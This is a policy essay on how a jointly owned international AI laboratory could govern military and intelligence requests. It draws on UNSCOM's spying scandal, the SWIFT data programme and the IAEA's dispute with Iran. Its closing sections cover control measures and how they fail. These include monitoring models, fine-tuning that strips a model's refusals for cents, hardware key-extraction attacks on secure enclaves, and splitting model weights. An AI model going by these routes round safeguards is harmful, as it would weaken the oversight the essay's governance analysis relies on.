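A *Washington Post* article of 8 January 1999, which Klevnas reposted in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, described the operation. Inspectors took their recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. This was too slow to warn a team that guards were emptying the next site, but it taught UNSCOM how Iraq hid things. In March 1998 the United States took over. It replaced the scanners with automatic devices that sent the signals by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), and gave the results only to the new chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy. Unlike Israel, the NSA supplied only partial transcripts. American officials said that UNSCOM received everything relevant to its work, but UNSCOM had no way of checking this. Some of its officials became so suspicious that the Americans let them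 see the raw material at NSA headquarters.

UNSCOM started the operation, but within two years the member with the best equipment controlled it. The Clinton administration confirmed the interceptions and argued, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, that UN resolutions explicitly called for intelligence support and that Iraq was to blame for using the same people to guard its weapons and its president. This is a decent defence of intercepting the communications, but a weaker one of keeping any intelligence that UNSCOM did not receive.

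A second operation is harder to defend. On 2 March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that American technicians who had installed UNSCOM's remote cameras in 1996 had hidden antennas in the equipment to pick up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, points out that this was done without UNSCOM's knowledge, and that the information had nothing to do with banned weapons. Ekeus, Butler and the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, all denied knowing about it. A White House spokesman acknowledged gathering intelligence but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had been kept in the dark, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

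The evidence for the scanner operation is solid, because both American and UN officials described it. The claim about hidden antennas comes from unnamed officials and was never fully confirmed, but the White House's reply was far from a denial. The weakest of the three claims is Ritter's, that nine CIA officials were on an inspection team in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have orchestrated it. Other members may also have used inspectors to spy. An article published by FAS (1999), an American scientists' organisation, accuses France and Russia of doing so to help them do business with Iraq.

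### What the inspectors lost

Iraq had stopped UNSCOM's inspections in August 1998 and its monitoring in October, before the spying reports appeared. UNSCOM's staff left Baghdad just before American and British air strikes that December. The reports made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. Sources in Annan's office told newspapers that information gathered through UNSCOM had helped Washington choose targets for those strikes. Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, wrote that officials worried the uproar could damage other UN disarmament work too.

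Russia and China demanded Butler's replacement, and France wanted inspectors who were not on loan from governments, RFE/RL reported. Butler announced in February that he would not seek another term. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM by 11 votes to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining. China's delegate said that UNSCOM had misled the Council and acted without its authorisation, according to the UN's *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq* (1999). *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, from Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war, attributes the decision to allegations of bias and of spying by Western agencies.

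UNSCOM had done its main job well, but it still faced an argument about whom it worked for. According to the UN panel that reviewed its work, in Amorim (1999), *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, it had destroyed or accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles and dealt with more than 88,000 chemical munitions.

Its successor, UNMOVIC, hired its own people. In April 2000 its chairman, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, put forward a plan under which the UN would pay the staff and they could not take instructions from any government. Experts provided free by governments would need Blix's personal approval. United Nations (2000) reproduces the plan, which also sent all intelligence from governments through Blix or a single office. The flow had to be "one-way only", so governments could pass on tips and answer questions about them but would get nothing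 in return. Blix explained in October 2002 that governments would still benefit because the inspectors would visit the most interesting sites.

It is hard to tell whether these rules restored trust. Iraq kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years, then let its inspectors in under threat of invasion in November 2002. They had found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons when they left in March 2003, but the invasion went ahead anyway.

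A pooled AI body could easily repeat UNSCOM's staffing mistake. Few civilian engineers are cleared to work on intelligence data, so the obvious way to serve an intelligence agency is to borrow its staff. Those staff would then work close to the model weights and other members' files.

### SWIFT and the American Treasury

SWIFT, which is based in Belgium, carries the messages that tell banks whom to pay, but doesn't move the money itself. The messages contain names, account details and amounts. In *The European Parliament shoots down the EU/US SWIFT agreement*, Pisanò put SWIFT's share of international financial transactions at 80%. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury wanted the message data to trace terrorists' money.

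SWIFT kept a copy of its messages at a data centre in the United States, so the Treasury could demand them with subpoenas that needed no judge's approval. SWIFT complied but bargained for limits. The Treasury could search the data only for terrorism investigations, an outside auditor checked its searches, and SWIFT employees could watch them and stop improper ones.

The *New York Times* revealed the programme in June 2006. That September the Belgian privacy authority found that SWIFT had broken European data-protection rules. The central banks that supervise SWIFT, including the European Central Bank, had known about the subpoenas since 2002. They considered privacy outside their responsibilities and did not alert the privacy authorities, who might have objected.

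SWIFT then redesigned its network to keep messages from within Europe on European computers. As the European Parliament noted, this would have cut the Treasury off from much of the messages it had been receiving, so Washington needed an agreement with the EU. Moving the computers gave Europeans more bargaining power than three years of criticism had. EU ministers signed an interim deal on 30 November 2009, one day before a new treaty gave the European Parliament a veto over such agreements. The Parliament rejected the deal on 11 February 2010 by 378 votes to 196, with 31 abstentions. Its press release, reproduced in Statewatch's *European Parliament votes down SWIFT agreement with the USA*, cites concerns about privacy, proportionality and reciprocity.

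The Parliament approved a revised agreement that July by 484 votes to 109. Under the new terms, the EU's police agency, Europol, checks each American request before SWIFT sends data, searches must start from existing evidence of a link to terrorism, and an EU official in Washington monitors the searches. These checks were weaker in practice. In 2011 Europol's data-protection supervisors reported that the written requests were too vague to assess and that the Americans had given some of the reasons orally. Europol had approved every request, and it was not a neutral judge because it also received leads from the programme.

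American Banker's *EU Rejects US Data Sharing Plan* reports that in 2010 the US mission to the EU credited the programme with helping to foil a 2006 plot to blow up airliners over the Atlantic, and with more than 1,500 reports to European police. Finextra's *Parliament votes to scrap EU-US Swift data transfer deal* reports that the American official in charge told *Der Spiegel* it had helped break up terrorist cells in Europe. These claims come from the people running the programme, and British police already had the airline plotters under surveillance. A 2013 joint review by the European Commission and the Treasury gave better-documented cases, such as tracing within hours how Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, had moved his money. There is therefore good evidence that payment data speeds up investigations, but much thinner evidence that it prevents attacks, because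 nobody has published a comparison with what the police would have found through ordinary requests to individual banks.

SWIFT kept its business after the scandal, probably because banks had no comparable network to move to. A pooled AI body might lose business after a similar scandal, since its members could buy models elsewhere unless it had an exclusive mandate.

### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

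The IAEA reports to a board of 35 governments, which declared on 12 June 2025 that Iran had breached its inspection obligations. Israel attacked the next day, bombing nuclear sites and killing scientists, and the United States joined in nine days later. Iran complained in a letter to the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, that the attack had come after its repeated warnings to him. The agency published the letter as *INFCIRC/1301* (2025).

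Ebrahim Rasouli, an adviser to the speaker of Iran's parliament, soon went further. He claimed on Lebanese television that Grossi had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists and that inspectors had spied on nuclear facilities, according to Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025). A new law had already suspended Iran's cooperation with the agency.

No published evidence supports the claim about the names. Four Iranian nuclear scientists died in attacks between 2010 and 2012, years before Grossi took office, and Iran blamed Israel for those too, so Israel probably had its own sources. Just before the 2025 war, Iran leaked documents that it may have obtained by hacking. The Jerusalem Post described the leak as an attempt to discredit Grossi and Israel's envoy to the agency. Israel is a member of the IAEA, so contact with Israel is part of the director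 general's job.

The IAEA had made its own accusation in May 2025, when it told member states it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed confidential agency documents, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). It is also well documented that Israel gives information to the agency. In 2018 Israeli agents stole part of Iran's nuclear archive, and Israel later shared documents from it with the inspectors. UNMOVIC's rules would have allowed the agency to receive such information, but Iran alleges that information also left the agency.

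Some information gets out without spying. On 13 November 2026 the IAEA sent its members a confidential report on Iran, and journalists read it the same day. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes its contents. Whatever inspectors learn in Iran may therefore reach governments that have bombed it, and Iran has reason to worry about that even if Rasouli's claim is false. The United States also recently offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran raised the offer in a letter to the agency.

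A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, brought more strikes on nuclear facilities. Since June 2025 the agency has inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. It can't verify the 440.9 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60%, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. Its guidelines call for a check every month. It also doesn't know exactly where a new enrichment plant at Isfahan is. In June Grossi said inspections were "going to happen", according to Euronews' *IAEA chief* (2026). But Iran told the agency in November that it could not discuss them while President Trump was threatening more attacks. At the board meeting on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026). Iran's envoy replied that this blamed the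 victim instead of the aggressor, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster.

Iran's spying charge may be an excuse for hiding its uranium. Either way, the charge is politically useful because people remember UNSCOM. An AI body that had openly helped one member's intelligence service would find it much harder to rebut the next accusation, even a false one.

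### Whose war, and whose suspects?

A board that grants a military request has to judge the war behind it acceptable. In March 2003 Poland sent special forces to join the invasion of Iraq, while France and Germany opposed the war. All three are now founders of EFAI. Suppose they had owned a shared AI laboratory then, and Poland had asked it to sort satellite images for its troops. If the board had approved, French and German taxpayers would have paid for part of a war their governments rejected. By refusing, it would have told an ally that its war was illegitimate while its soldiers were fighting. Even if the work had been run as an optional programme, like those at the European Space Agency, French and German taxpayers would still have shared the cost of the underlying model.

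Counterterrorism requests raise the same problem with people. Building a screening tool requires deciding who counts as a suspect, and friendly governments disagree. In 2013 the EU listed the military wing of Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement, as a terrorist group, while the United States already listed the whole organisation. Turkey held up Sweden's entry into NATO for nearly two years, partly because it said that Sweden was sheltering terrorists. In December 2022 Sweden's supreme court blocked the extradition of a journalist Turkey wanted. If both countries belonged to a pooled body and Turkey asked it to search messages for associates of people on Turkey's list, the body would have to side with either a Turkish prosecutor or a Swedish court.

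Rival members would have trouble even with defensive requests, since a report on a flaw in one member's power grid may also explain how to attack another's. If the United States and China both joined a body like MAGIC, it would face this problem from the start.

The board would seldom have independent information. The government making the request would describe the threat and supply the intelligence behind it, and could withhold anything that weakened its case. UNSCOM was in that position with the NSA's transcripts. The board could insist on seeing the raw evidence, but few intelligence services would show it to a dozen foreign governments, some of which might pass it on.

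### Secrecy, targets and rivals

Such requests would probably go to a small committee, because a plan known to the full board can leak before the operation starts. The other members would keep approving budgets without knowing what the money supported. Under UNSCOM's arrangement, two people had the transcripts, and under SWIFT's, central bankers kept the secret. Outsiders learned about both operations from newspapers, and the arguments were worse because they came late. Secrecy would also prevent the body's researchers from warning colleagues about a dangerous failure they saw during classified work.

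Helping an army can also change the legal status of the developer's data centres. Under the law of war, a civilian object can become a lawful target if its use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A data centre that only trains models for hospitals is protected, but one that runs an army's targeting software might not be. That data centre could be in a member state that has no part in the war. Attacking it there would widen the conflict, so an enemy might prefer a cyberattack or sabotage. This is an inference from the legal rules, as no state has yet attacked a shared AI laboratory.

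SWIFT gives some evidence of how outsiders react. The EU made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks in 2012. Russia began building its own payment messaging system in 2014, after Western politicians talked of cutting off its banks, and China launched a payment system in 2015, though mainly to promote its currency. The EU then cut several large Russian banks off from SWIFT in 2022. States were reacting to the threat of exclusion more than to the Treasury's access to data. A frontier AI body would give them more cause for alarm, since it could strengthen its members' weapons, and outsiders could not verify that its work was defensive. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that IAEA-style inspections have applied largely to regional powers, and that great powers have not accepted anything as intrusive. A rival government that can't check will probably assume the worst and speed up its own programme.

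### From supplier to judge

Many approvals might turn a laboratory into a security institution, although a few would not. Governments might not notice when the change happened. The table shows one plausible route.

| Stage | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Service | The body helps a member's armed forces under a general rule such as "lawful defence" | Seen at Inmarsat, which served authorised UN forces |
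| Precedent | Another member cites that approval, and refusing it would imply that its war is less lawful | Inference |
| Review office | The body hires security-cleared staff to assess requests, using facts from members' intelligence services | Partly seen in Europol's checks on the US Treasury |
| Anticipation | Governments plan operations around the answer they expect and compete for seats on the board | Inference |
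| Authority | A refusal can stop a campaign, so the board effectively decides which wars members can fight | Inference; requires an exclusive mandate or a very large technical lead |

The precedent set by approving a request probably matters most. A company can turn down a customer without explaining itself, but governments expect an organisation they jointly own to treat them equally, so later applicants could cite each reason the board gives as a rule. After ten years the board would have a body of case law on self-defence, written by officials who were chosen to supervise AI research. The UN Security Council already has the job of judging threats to peace. It does this badly when a permanent member is involved, but its powers come from a treaty that nearly every state has signed, while the AI body's would come from owning a good model.

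SWIFT is the best counterexample. It has given investigators data for a quarter of a century and disconnected whole banking systems without becoming a judge of terrorism or war, because governments made those decisions and SWIFT carried them out. An AI body whose members all belonged to the EU could likewise follow EU sanctions and terrorist lists. That would not help with most military requests, since the EU has no common procedure for deciding whether a member's war is lawful. A body with members from several continents would lack even a common terrorist list.

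The final stage is the least certain, because an army that can buy a good model elsewhere can ignore the board's opinion. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn in general terms that an international monopoly may erode national sovereignty. This could happen, for example, if the board's refusal could stop a military campaign.

### The case for agreeing

One argument for saying yes is that attackers can use AI without the body's approval. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a small American drug company that used AI to look for toxic molecules. Within hours it had a list of 40,000 possible toxins, and the software predicted that many would be far deadlier than VX, the most toxic nerve agent known. Designing a molecule is much easier than making and spreading it, but defenders who learn about it first can prepare detectors and treatments. The step from idea to attack is shorter in cyberspace. If criminals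 and hostile states have models only a few months behind the frontier, giving defenders a better model offers them a brief chance to find software flaws first.

Refusing all work with armies and spies could waste that chance. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which protects hospitals and water companies from hackers, is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence service. A laboratory that turned away every intelligence service would also turn away the people who repair civilian systems. Many of those repairs would also protect countries outside the membership, because they use the same software.

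Voters in a democracy may also want their money to buy protection. In spring 2025 Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, found that 81% of respondents favoured a common defence and security policy. This general support shows little about shared AI, but it makes it hard to argue that a European laboratory would betray its public by helping with air defence. The SWIFT votes are better evidence because they concerned a specific service to a security agency. Elected politicians rejected it when the safeguards were poor and accepted it by more than four to one after five months of renegotiation.

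An alliance can also settle part of the argument about legitimacy in advance. All seven founders of EFAI belong to both NATO and the EU, whose treaties commit them to help a member that suffers an armed attack. If a foreign army invaded Poland, it would be strange for the other six to send ammunition while their joint laboratory declined to help Polish engineers repair a power station's software. This argument is very strong when a member's territory is attacked, but it doesn't cover an operation like the 2003 invasion of Iraq, or a list of domestic suspects.

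In a 2023 article in the *Journal of Democracy*, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, proposed a network of non-profit laboratories with public money and multilateral governance. The laboratories would study how to make AI safe and prepare defences against AI that escapes human control or that someone uses as a weapon. Bengio developed the idea in 2024 in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, which lists four threats: attacks by adversaries, damage to democracy, extreme concentration of power and loss of control. Governments should be able to share some of the research, such as general methods for evaluating risk, but work that also makes AI more capable would increase all four threats if it spread.

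A laboratory of this kind could not refuse all security work, because it would exist to defend against hostile AI. But its work would differ from most of what defence ministries ask for. It might build a system that detects AI-run cyberattacks, which every member could use without anyone having to rule on a particular war. However, to build a good detector, its researchers would have to understand the attacks and probably reproduce them. A member that wanted a weapon could then ask for the attacks used in testing.

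Others want democracies to go further and work together to get ahead of their rivals. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a coalition of democracies that would secure its chip supply, scale up quickly and use AI to achieve military superiority. The coalition would then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they supported its aims. Belfield's allied partnership has a similar logic. If an authoritarian state gained that superiority first, no peaceful-purposes clause would bind its armed forces, and a laboratory that had refused military work would have helped nobody. Supporters can add that democracies have courts, parliaments and newspapers that expose abuses, as they eventually did with UNSCOM and SWIFT. Amodei's later dispute with the Pentagon shows that someone can hold this view and still refuse particular uses.

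Bengio's main objection is to racing an adversary to human-level AI, which could greatly increase the danger to democracy and the risk of losing control. He warns that dealing with one threat while neglecting the others could be a monumental mistake. The coalition's members would also disagree among themselves, as they did over Iraq. Shared values make such disputes rarer, but a board would still have to settle those that arise, probably during a war.

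Placing several laboratories in different countries, as Bengio suggests, would spread power more widely. If each had its own board, a government turned down by one could ask another, and no single group of officials would control what members' armies could do. But a government planning something abusive could take its request to whichever board was most likely to agree.

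## Which rules could govern security requests?

The founders of a pooled body could choose among at least five rules for security requests. They could ban security work, permit a fixed list of defensive services, run an optional defence programme with its own staff and money, give members the model weights and let each decide, or vote on every request after an independent review. The choice matters most when a government asks for something that is legal in its own country but disputed in a neighbouring one.

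Suppose police in one member state raid a group their government has banned as a terrorist organisation. They seize 60 phones and a server with four million messages in five languages, and the interior ministry asks the body to work out who belongs to the group. The group also runs a registered charity in a neighbouring member state, and several thousand of the people in the messages live there.

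The hard part of the job is deciding who counts as a member. One person in the data pays monthly dues, another forwards speeches, and another once drove a cousin to a meeting. Whoever writes the model's instructions has to define membership, and that definition largely determines who becomes a suspect.

| Rule | Who decides | Who knows | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | The director, applying the charter | The director's office and the ministry | The director |
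| Permitted list | The body's lawyers, who check the request against the list | The staff who handle it | The director, or members who dispute the lawyers' reading |
| Optional programme | The members that pay for the programme | Those members and the programme's cleared staff | A majority of those members |
| Weights to members | The requesting government | Its own agencies | Its own courts and parliament |
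| Votes with review | The board, after a panel reports | The board, the panel and a few engineers | A blocking minority, or the panel if its findings bind the board |

### Refusing by rule

CERN's wording would not stop this request, because a police search of seized phones for suspects is not "work for military requirements". A full ban would have to cover counterterrorism and police intelligence as well as defence. But the same police force may want help with tax fraud or missing children, and few governments would sign a charter that excluded those. A clearer rule would exclude any work that identifies people for arrest or surveillance, whichever agency asks for it.

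Even a well-drafted ban stops only requests that governments make openly. If the body sells ordinary access to its model, the ministry can have a software company with an account upload the messages, or it can use an older open model. A ban therefore protects the body's staff and reputation better than it protects the people whose messages are on the phones.

A list of permitted services might include repairing flaws in civilian software and detecting cyberattacks run by AI. It would not include picking suspects out of seized data, so the body would again refuse. The ministry could then split the job into separate requests, asking for a translation one day, a list of names the next, and a chart of who wrote to whom the day after. None of these looks like security work, and a newspaper with leaked files might ask for the same things. The ministry could also ask the body to check the phones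 for malicious software, which sounds defensive, and then keep whatever else the check turned up.

Who receives a service's results would be a better test than whether the service is defensive. Founders could limit the list of permitted services to those whose results, such as a repaired program or an attack detector, eventually go to all members. A list of suspects would fail that test because no ministry would circulate it to twenty governments. The test is too strict for emergencies, since a hospital under attack needs immediate help for itself alone. For these cases, founders could let the body help at once and share what it learned later. They would also need a demanding procedure for changing the list, because a majority that could add services to it could permit anything.

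### Letting willing members go ahead

An optional defence programme could work like the ones at the European Space Agency, where only the paying members vote. The request would go to the programme's own board, and the programme's security-cleared staff would do the work on separate computers. The neighbouring state that tolerates the charity would probably have stayed out, so it would have no vote and might not learn that thousands of its residents were in the data.

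European law has dealt with a similar problem. In 2020 French police hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone network that many criminals used, and police in other countries received the messages. In April 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that a member state must notify another when it intercepts the communications of people there. It also ruled that criminal courts must disregard such evidence if the accused cannot comment on it effectively and it is likely to weigh heavily in the verdict. The notification rule concerns interception, so it would not automatically cover phones that police seized in a raid. A programme's charter could still adopt both principles by requiring notice to the other state and a record of the model's work that a defence lawyer could test. Intelligence services would resist giving notice, because an official in the other state might tip off the group under investigation.

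The programme's money is easier to keep separate than its knowledge. Its engineers would learn how to link one person's names across several languages, a technique their civilian colleagues would want for medical records. If the body shares the technique, members that refused to fund the programme still benefit from its work. Otherwise, the body needs two separate teams, and researchers are scarce.

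The body could also come to depend on the programme's income. If the common budget is €2 billion a year and the programme adds €200 million, closing it would cost the body about 9% of its income. If the programme adds €2 billion, closing it would cost half, and the director could hardly refuse the members that pay for it. Founders could cap the programme's share of income and require every member's consent to raise the cap.

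Handing over the weights goes further and amounts to the Space Station's rule that each partner judges the uses of what it provides. The ministry would run the job on its own computers, and the neighbour might first hear of it when border police arrested one of its residents. This is reasonable in a country with independent judges, who know its law better than an international board would and have power over its police. It protects nobody in a country whose judges have lost their independence, and if that happened after delivery, the body could not take the weights back.

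Each additional copy also raises the chance of theft. Suppose, for illustration, that thieves have a 2% chance each year of stealing any given copy. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft within five years is about 10% with one copy and 87% with twenty. Nobody knows the real figure, but when Belfield wrote in 2024, no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the American think tank RAND, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders.

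### Voting on each request

If the whole board votes, the neighbour hears about the request before any arrests and can argue against it. An independent panel would report before the vote. It could check whether a judge had authorised the search, how the ministry defined membership, how often the model wrongly flagged people in a sample, and what would happen to data about residents of other states. SWIFT's auditors only had to check searches against one agreed purpose, whereas this panel would also have to judge whether the purpose was acceptable.

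Some of these rules have already been proposed. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes safeguards for an AI project run by the US government alone. They include a board whose decisions bind the project, internal auditors, and a dissent channel that must resolve complaints, not merely record them. A stand-in would speak for the employee to protect their anonymity. An engineer who noticed that the supposed terrorists were mostly striking teachers would need such a channel, since secrecy rules would prevent the engineer from going to a newspaper. But the proposed board would consist of technical experts, and whether a group deserves its ban is not a technical question, so a multinational panel would need judges too.

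Speed would be a problem, because suspects flee once they hear of a raid. Hastings-Woodhouse describes an American system for urgent intelligence messages, set up in 1959, that within a year cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. That system only delivered messages, but a panel has to read evidence and agree on a finding, so two or three days seems a realistic minimum. The charter would need an emergency procedure, which governments would be tempted to overuse.

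The closest real equivalent to this request is the work of Europol, which searches large sets of seized data for national police forces. In January 2022, the EU's data-protection supervisor ordered Europol to erase older data on people with no established link to crime. That June, the European Parliament and the member governments changed Europol's rules so that it could keep analysing much of the data. The supervisor did its job well, but the legislators overrode its decision. They did so openly, which is better than ignoring the order, but a panel at an AI body would need stronger protection. Changing the panel's powers should take more votes than approving a request.

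### Counting the votes

A careful review matters little if one member can pass a request by itself. In MacAskill's design, which Forethought published in January 2026, votes are proportional to shares, and the United States holds 52 of every 100. The other eight founders together hold 15. Another 10 go free to countries that stop training frontier models on their own. Other countries, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23, but only countries can vote.

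Routine decisions need a simple majority. The United States can pass or defeat a routine request alone, because everyone else together has at most 48 votes. If Germany asked for help with the seized phones and the United States objected, the request would fail even if every other founder supported it.

Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States would have to persuade five other founders, and any four founders could block a major decision, even though four average founders together hold only about 7.5 shares.

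The two-thirds vote is a much weaker check than the founder rule, because the result depends on how many shares vote. Unsold shares and shares held by companies cannot vote, and it is unclear whether free shares can. The proposal ties votes to equity, but it reserves board seats for countries that have contributed more than 1% of the investment, and most recipients of free shares would have contributed nothing.

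| Shares that vote | Total | US share of the vote | Extra shares the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All except the free shares | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| All except 13 that companies have bought | 87 | 59.8% | 6 |
| All except the 23 for sale | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders' shares only | 67 | 77.6% | None |

If all 100 shares vote, the United States needs nearly every other founder or some outside support to reach two thirds. The nine founders together have 67 votes, a third of a vote more than required. If 78 or fewer shares vote, the United States has two thirds by itself. This would probably be the case in the early years, before other countries had bought many shares. It would last if companies bought most of the remaining shares.

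In that case the founder rule would be the only check on Washington, but it appears only in the main text of the note. The draft treaty in the appendix requires just a two-thirds share of the vote for major decisions. Under the draft, with 77 shares voting, the United States could release the model weights or amend the treaty without any other founder's support. This looks like an oversight in what MacAskill calls work in progress, but a negotiator could easily copy the draft without noticing. The treaty could fix this by repeating the founder rule and requiring two thirds of all shares, whether or not their holders can vote.

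Early Intelsat handled the same problem with a fixed margin. The 1964 agreement, reprinted by FCDO (1966), gave each signatory as many votes as its quota, and the United States had about 60%. Important decisions needed the American votes plus 12.5 points from other members. Britain had 8.4 points and France and West Germany had 6.1 each, so Britain and France could supply the margin together, but France and West Germany would fall just short. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points combined, so the European signatories, with 30.5, could block an important decision if they were united.

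It could not always block one for long, because the margin for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. That was exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. Forethought reports that the members made most decisions unanimously. The rules probably had their effect in the bargaining beforehand, since everyone could calculate who would win a vote.

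When every share votes, MacAskill's rule is about as demanding as Intelsat's was. The United States would need 14.7 of the 48 votes it does not hold (31%), compared with 12.5 of about 39 (32%) at Intelsat. But Intelsat required a margin on top of the American votes, so the United States always needed some allies, whereas under MacAskill's two-thirds rule it could need none.

### Routine or major?

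MacAskill's two lists of major decisions include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and the basic principles the AI must follow, but neither list mentions security requests. Suppose the United States is the member that wants help with the seized phones, and four other founders object. An American official could say that the body deployed the model long ago and that the ministry is just another customer. The request would then be routine and pass with 52 votes. A Canadian official could reply that adapting the model for police work is a new deployment. The request would then be major and fail, because only five of the nine founders support it.

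The facts, votes and objections are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on the label. The note does not specify who chooses the label. If a simple majority chooses it, the United States controls the choice. Intelsat's agreement avoided much of this problem by listing fourteen important decisions in advance.

A charter could also define major requests by what they involve, such as personal data about people in another member state. This rule would cover the seized phones, but most counterterrorism requests would also qualify, and four small founders could stall them all. That risk is probably acceptable when the result is a list of people to arrest. It would be too great for repairs to a power grid, but a rule about personal data would rarely cover those.

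Belfield expects an allied project to do without such votes. Formal voting could cause deadlock or leave the United States outvoted, so the American government would more likely make the decisions, while allies and companies could object and withdraw. An ally that disliked the seized-data request could do either, but hardly any government would give up frontier AI over one police operation, so the threat to leave would matter only in much larger disputes.

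### What the technology can enforce

As long as the body runs the model itself, it can use a second model to search the traffic for forbidden work. Forethought suggested in 2025 that AI might make monitoring robust enough to keep base models out of military use. That seems plausible for obvious cases, such as a request for help with a missile design. In the case of the seized phones, the customer's identity reveals more than the text of the prompt. A monitor could detect an upload of four million private messages, but it would need good account checks to tell a ministry's contractor from a newspaper.

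Hosting the model also allows a customer to be cut off quickly, possibly by someone other than the body. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Claude Mythos 5 on 2 June 2026. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national. The department lifted the order on 1 July, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write that its stated reason had proved exaggerated. A pooled body on one state's territory could face the same kind of order, so the host state belongs in the last column of the table of rules unless the founding treaty excludes it. The episode gives defence ministries a good argument for demanding their own copy of the model.

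Once a state has its own copy of the model, the logs are in its data centre, and it can edit them or refuse to hand them over. Engineers could mark each copy slightly differently, which might help investigators trace a stolen copy to the member that lost it, but investigators could not tell from the mark what a member had done with the model.

The body could also give members separate versions of the model that lack some abilities. Training a model to refuse certain requests is not a lasting way to do this, because further training can undo it. In 2023 researchers removed most of the refusals from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 by training it further on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data works better. In August 2025 O'Brien, Casper and colleagues reported in *Deep Ignorance* that they had removed texts relevant to biological weapons from a model's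 training data. The model then resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to put the knowledge back, though it could still use such information when it was supplied in the prompt.

That method would help against weapons research, but not against the seized-data request. Reading messages, recognising nicknames and noticing who knows whom are general language skills, and a model without them would be useless to everyone. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on military intelligence and targeting, makes the related argument that the AI policy debate has concentrated on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and has relied too much on limits on computing power and on the release of weights. A member could search the phones with a model well below any such computing limit.

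MacAskill's plan to divide the encrypted weights among the founders relies partly on a decades-old, mathematically sound technique. The body splits the encryption key into nine parts, so that any six can rebuild it but any five reveal nothing. However, the processor has to use the decrypted weights to answer questions. Six founders can therefore control whether the model starts, but their parts of the key don't let them approve or refuse each question that follows. If the machine is in a state's own data centre, that state can also try to copy the weights while they are in use.

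Some chips are designed to prevent this by keeping data encrypted everywhere outside the processor. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems. The researchers could use those keys to undermine similar protections on Nvidia's AI chips. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which a host state has. Abecassis and colleagues expect that better hardware security may one day make it much harder for a data centre's owner to exploit such access, but founders cannot yet rely on that against a government.

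The founders could also keep the model permanently split up. A large model processes text through many layers in sequence, so each of the nine founders could run a ninth of them and pass the result on. For each word or part of a word, a signal would have to pass through all nine countries, from Canada to New Zealand, which would take perhaps 50,000 kilometres of cable and a quarter of a second. A report of 5,000 such pieces would take at least 20 minutes, which is slow but acceptable for the work on the seized phones. Any founder could stop the work by switching off its part, so blocking it would no longer take four founders. But the country that ran the first layers could probably reconstruct the messages, so the ministry would in effect be showing its evidence to a foreign government.

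Splitting the model also conflicts with a popular way of pooling computers. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey recommend distributed training, in which data centres in several countries work on the same model, although nobody has yet demonstrated the newest techniques at the scale of the largest models. In a common version, each centre trains a complete copy and the centres periodically combine their changes. Every host country would then have the full weights within its borders before the founders had agreed on any rule for using them. Mid-sized states without one very large data centre may have to choose between distributed training and splitting the model.

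Chips could enforce some rules after delivery. Belfield describes chips that slow down or stop unless an outside party keeps sending a signed certificate, and chips that start a large training run only when every party has approved it. These features need more research, and manufacturers would have to build them into new chips. A lapsed certificate would stop both the police work and the hospital work on the same machines, and the body would first have to find out about the police work. A state could also move the weights to ordinary chips, which are too slow to train a frontier model but can run a finished one.

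The body would still control the next model and could refuse to send it to a member that broke the rules. That would worry an army trying to stay ahead of a rival, but a ministry that wanted to search seized phones could keep using the old copy for years.
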